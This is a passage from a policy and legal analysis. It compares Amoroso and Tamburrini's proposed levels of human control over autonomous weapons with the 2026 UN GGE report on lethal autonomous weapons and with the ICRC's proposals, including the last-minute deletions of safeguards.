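
The rule is therefore stricter than the five levels alone. A person might choose every target from a list, as L2 requires, and still lack meaningful control because she can't tell how the program made the list.

### Does choosing from a list amount to control?

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz doubts that people can meaningfully control weapons that rely on AI, even when a person makes the final decision. She argues that the software shapes what operators notice, what options they consider and how quickly they act.

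One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles. The army wanted ATLAS to let crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. It lists "objects of interest", and a person chooses among them. This is close to L2, so the authors' default might permit it.

Schwarz's argument weakens the case that L2 is safe. An operator with two minutes and a clear picture can question a list of targets, but one with five seconds will probably choose the first target on it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's requirements for training and design partly answer this objection. Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue that human control slows attacks to a pace that people can follow, except in some defensive uses. But L2 does not guarantee that pace, because it sets no minimum time for a decision. States could set a minimum, or limit how many targets an operator may handle per hour.

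### Can one scale cover every situation?

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes published another objection in 2016, warning that it may be hard to specify the right level of control for each use of a weapon because so much depends on context. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that negotiators do not have to foresee every situation, because the strict levels apply by default wherever negotiators have made no exception.

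Exercises at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research give some support to both sides. Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand describe six regional sessions with 198 experts from 75 countries in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). The organisers presented four scenarios from a land war between two states. They varied the risk to civilians and whether the target was mobile, inhabited or in a known location. For each step of an attack, from finding the target to assessing the damage, the experts chose among four degrees of control.

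Persi Paoli and colleagues concluded that the right control depends on factors including the weapon, the target, the surroundings and the mission. This supports a differentiated policy. But the exercises allowed for a weapon that searches without supervision and needs approval only to fire, and the L1 to L5 scale does not separate searching from the later steps. The organisers also warned against applying conclusions from one scenario to other contexts. Exceptions would therefore have to be narrow, so they would take longer to negotiate.

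### Why would states agree?

Two further objections follow from the wording of the proposal. They are inferences, not published criticisms.

The exceptions depend on the kind of agreement that states have failed to reach for years. In their 2021 paper, Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree by consensus that a lower level of control is sufficient, so a government hostile to Israel could block the exception for Iron Dome. The 2019 papers suggest a less demanding procedure. Once states had agreed on the general exceptions, a government might only have to tell the others which weapon it wanted to treat differently and which exception applied. This would avoid a veto over each weapon, but it would let governments decide for themselves whether their weapons qualified. The 2019 report mentions a proposal to make cheating harder by having states keep records of every engagement and hand them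 over if there is enough evidence of a violation.

States that own these weapons also have little reason to accept the default. If talks on the exceptions failed, they would be limited to L1 and L2, a restriction they do not face today. They could protect themselves by insisting that the treaty list the main exceptions from the start.

Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the prospect of exceptions will make a treaty more acceptable to these states. They suggest that willing states negotiate elsewhere if the CCW remains blocked, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined that treaty, and a treaty on AWS without them would not cover many of the weapons that prompted the debate.

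The default might restrict the United States less than it appears to. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the Pentagon's 2012 directive already distinguished between uses much as they do. Without special approval, it allowed fully autonomous targeting only for non-lethal force against objects, such as electronic jamming, and supervised autonomy only for defending crewed bases and vehicles against incoming objects. But senior officials could waive these limits, and under a treaty the United States would need other states' consent to do so.

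## The 2026 Geneva text compared with the authors' rule

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements of a possible instrument on lethal AWS (document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 states had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The elements began as the "rolling text", a draft that the group's Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and revised until the final week. They are not binding, and the group left the decision on how to take them forward to the Review Conference in November.

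### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal AWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without an operator intervening.

This description covers both weapons that most governments accept and weapons that many want to ban. France's delegate supported it on that understanding on 31 August, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In his view, the paragraph defines which systems an instrument would cover, while other paragraphs set out what states may do with them.

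South Africa wanted the paragraph to refer to systems that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to make identification more certain. The group did not adopt the change. It might have backfired, since a weapon too crude to identify its targets properly could have fallen outside the description.

Shortly before the adoption, the Chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, whether a system counts as a lethal AWS depends on what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. Some delegations had proposed wording about a system's purpose or primary function, but the group did not accept it. On this reading, an air defence gun built to shoot down shells would probably count as a lethal AWS if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

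The Chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". A weapon apparently falls outside the description if the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks only that formation. The description covers the weapon if they have given it only a class of targets, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to hit.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar distinction. Paragraph 25 would probably not cover their example of a salvo of missiles fired at tanks that an operator has already identified, but it would cover a Brimstone missile searching its kill box.

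An earlier version might have covered both. The wording the GGE provisionally agreed on in November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), referred to systems that "identify and/or select" a target. Missiles that only allocated tanks among themselves could have met that test.

### Where does the weapon end?

The international lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the words "operating together" leave the boundaries of a weapon unclear. The drafts of December 2025 and June 2026 had used "functionally integrated" instead. Sari reads that phrase as covering only the parts a weapon needs to work. It would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The Chair told delegates that the new wording had the same meaning, but Sari doubts this.

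The difference matters for armed forces that link many sensors, computers and launchers in one network. A drone might spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere classify it, and the nearest launcher fire. An hour later, other machines could be doing the same jobs. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to tell in advance which machines make up the weapon.

The word "capable" widens the description further, since any sensor that could contribute to an attack might count. States might then have to put ordinary surveillance equipment through the weapons reviews that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended it.

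The authors' five levels avoid part of this difficulty because they depend on whether a person or a program selects the target, regardless of where the program runs. But a treaty would still need to define which systems the levels apply to.

### How the wording on human control changed

Delegations spent part of their September 2025 session debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The next draft kept the phrase. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, called for such judgement and control to ensure that lethal AWS comply with international law, and listed measures that states "should" take:

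- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and with "due regard for ethical considerations".
- Make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
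- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to choose or approve a target. A Harpy-type drone with a mapped search area, a short time limit and a self-destruct mechanism could satisfy most of them without anyone watching it. Boxed autonomy is the closest match to the December draft among the uniform policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini tested.

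By the last week of the talks, the phrase had become "control and human judgment". The British delegate preferred the new order because only people exercise judgment, while states put control measures on their systems. "Human" seems to describe both nouns in the older phrase but only "judgment" in the newer one, so a state could argue that a timer or a geographic limit in the software counts as control.

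Other delegations understood the relationship between human judgment and control differently. Algeria, speaking for the African states in the CCW, wanted judgment to come before control and inform it, so that people remain meaningfully involved in decisions to use force. Brazil, speaking for 39 parties, still referred to "human judgment and control" and treated the two as the key concepts of the human element.

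The adopted report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict and specifies how people exercise them, according to the United Nations transcript of the Chair's summary to a preparatory meeting a week later.

Turkey gave the group a narrow interpretation of the text a few hours before its adoption. It said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood paragraph 36(d) to let a weapon act on its own within mission parameters that a person has authorised. One state's interpretation does not bind the others, but nobody objected before the Chair suspended the meeting.

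### What disappeared in the last two days

On Thursday, 3 September, the Chair circulated a revised draft that many delegations were ready to accept. Switzerland called it the minimum needed to move forward and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Russia welcomed it as a step in the right direction but wanted more "fine-tuning".

The Chair had already made one large cut himself, removing a paragraph in the December draft under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal AWS that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, he removed it because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

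The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards at the end of the talks. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the negotiations and on documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

According to the Post's account, as relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the two delegations made numerous changes over about 15 hours, in a closed session without cameras or civil society groups. One of the Post's sources called it death by a thousand paper cuts. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

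Some public evidence supports this account. The following week, Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, by "a few delegations", which he did not name. The numbering also suggests a cut, because the measures on control seem to have moved from paragraph 37 on Thursday to paragraph 36 by Friday evening.

The Post named three kinds of deleted safeguard:

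The December draft did not require predictable and reliable operation, so this requirement must have entered the text in 2026. On Thursday, Armenia's delegate welcomed "safeguards concerning reliability and bias" and hoped they would stay in the text.

The Chair's summary keeps part of the idea, a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. But a commander can know exactly what a warhead does without knowing how often the software mistakes a bus for a tank.

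According to the United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate noted that some of the disputed terms have separate technical meanings, and he supported a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable" and "explainable". Adding a qualifier would have been less drastic than deleting the terms.

The December draft mentioned ethics only once, in a clause of the measure on the chain of command. That clause asked only for "due regard" to ethical considerations.

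The first deletion that IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) lists is a requirement for human review of targets chosen by AI. The December draft had no such requirement. Its closest clause was about a person assessing legal obligations, so either negotiators added a stronger rule in 2026 or the Post was describing a similar clause.

A strict version, requiring a person to review every target just before the strike, would have changed the whole text. Under paragraph 25, a weapon is a lethal AWS because it operates without human intervention, and this review would be an intervention. States would in effect have agreed not to use these weapons autonomously, a result close to L3, where a person must approve each attack.

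There could be many targets to review. According to InternetUA, the Post reported that American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One person reviewing them around the clock would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

Neither government seems to have replied publicly to the Post's article. On Thursday the American delegate had given a general reason for making changes, when he asked that the text state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one, which he called a technical exercise. Predictability and ethics are not rules of IHL in themselves, so his argument would justify labelling them as good practice but not removing them, especially since the Pentagon's own directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment and testing under realistic conditions.

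Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report failed to reflect all the progress made, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, even with the changes.

### A default, or a general requirement?

There is no evidence that Amoroso and Tamburrini's article influenced the 2026 text. The comparison is an inference from the two documents and the record of the talks. The table also covers the ICRC's approach.

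| | Amoroso and Tamburrini | GGE report | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A person chooses each target (L1 or L2) | Control and human judgment, at no fixed level | Prohibit some AWS and restrict the rest |
| Who decides how much control is enough | States together, in a treaty | In practice, each state | States together, in a treaty that sets limits |
| Weapons that select people as targets | Ruled out almost entirely | No separate ban in the Chair's summary | Banned |

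The GGE report sets no default level of control from which exceptions could be made. A government developing a new weapon must decide for itself which mixture of limits, supervision and judgment will keep the weapon within the law. Russia's delegate favored this approach, telling the preparatory meeting that states should choose the "forms and methods" of control. The authors' rule would require the same government to keep a person choosing the targets until other states had agreed to less human control.

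Both approaches let human control vary with circumstances. The measures in the December draft applied equally to Iron Dome and the Harpy, and governments would have adjusted them in use. Amoroso and Tamburrini would write the difference between the two weapons into the treaty, leaving governments less room to adjust.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three roles, and the GGE report supports accountability the most. It includes measures on responsibility, and the December draft placed every lethal AWS under a human chain of command. These provisions help to identify who was in charge, but a commander whose drone hits a radar next to a school could have taken every listed measure and still plead that she did not foresee the strike.

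Protection against a malfunctioning weapon is less secure. The "and/or" in the December draft would let a state rely on a self-destruct mechanism and give nobody the means to call off an attack. That draft asked states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", which Amoroso and Tamburrini also want. But the reported removal of human review took away a chance for a person to catch the machine's mistakes.

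The report does least to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions over life and death. It requires control and human judgment as a means of complying with the law. If software one day complied better than any soldier, legal compliance would no longer give states a reason to involve a person in the decision, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person involved. The Holy See raised a similar concern on 31 August, quoting Pope Leo XIV's view that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation".

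### What the Red Cross would add

Three days before the final session began, the ICRC (2026) urged the group to keep all the elements in the draft and proposed further ones for a future treaty. It wanted to ban AWS designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict other AWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars, which are military in themselves. Under this restriction, an AWS could not attack a bridge, even if the bridge had become a lawful target because an army was using it.

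The ICRC and the authors use different methods but reach similar results on weapons that target people. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the sentry gun in the Korean demilitarised zone if a person approves each shot. The ICRC's ban would not cover the gun in that case, because it would no longer be acting as an AWS. Both proposals would forbid using the gun without such approval.

The ICRC and the authors differ over weapons that attack objects. A radar is military by nature, so the ICRC would let a supervised drone search for one, within limits on time and place, without a person choosing the target. If families had sheltered in the school next door, the two additions would not protect them, because the radar would still be a permitted type of target. Their safety would depend on how tight the limits were and whether the supervisor noticed them in time. The authors' default would protect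 them somewhat better, because a person would have to choose the radar before the drone attacked.

The ICRC's additions would fit into the GGE's text more easily than Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, because the text already combines prohibitions with restrictions. To adopt that rule, negotiators would have to add a default rule for who selects targets and then agree on which weapons to exempt.
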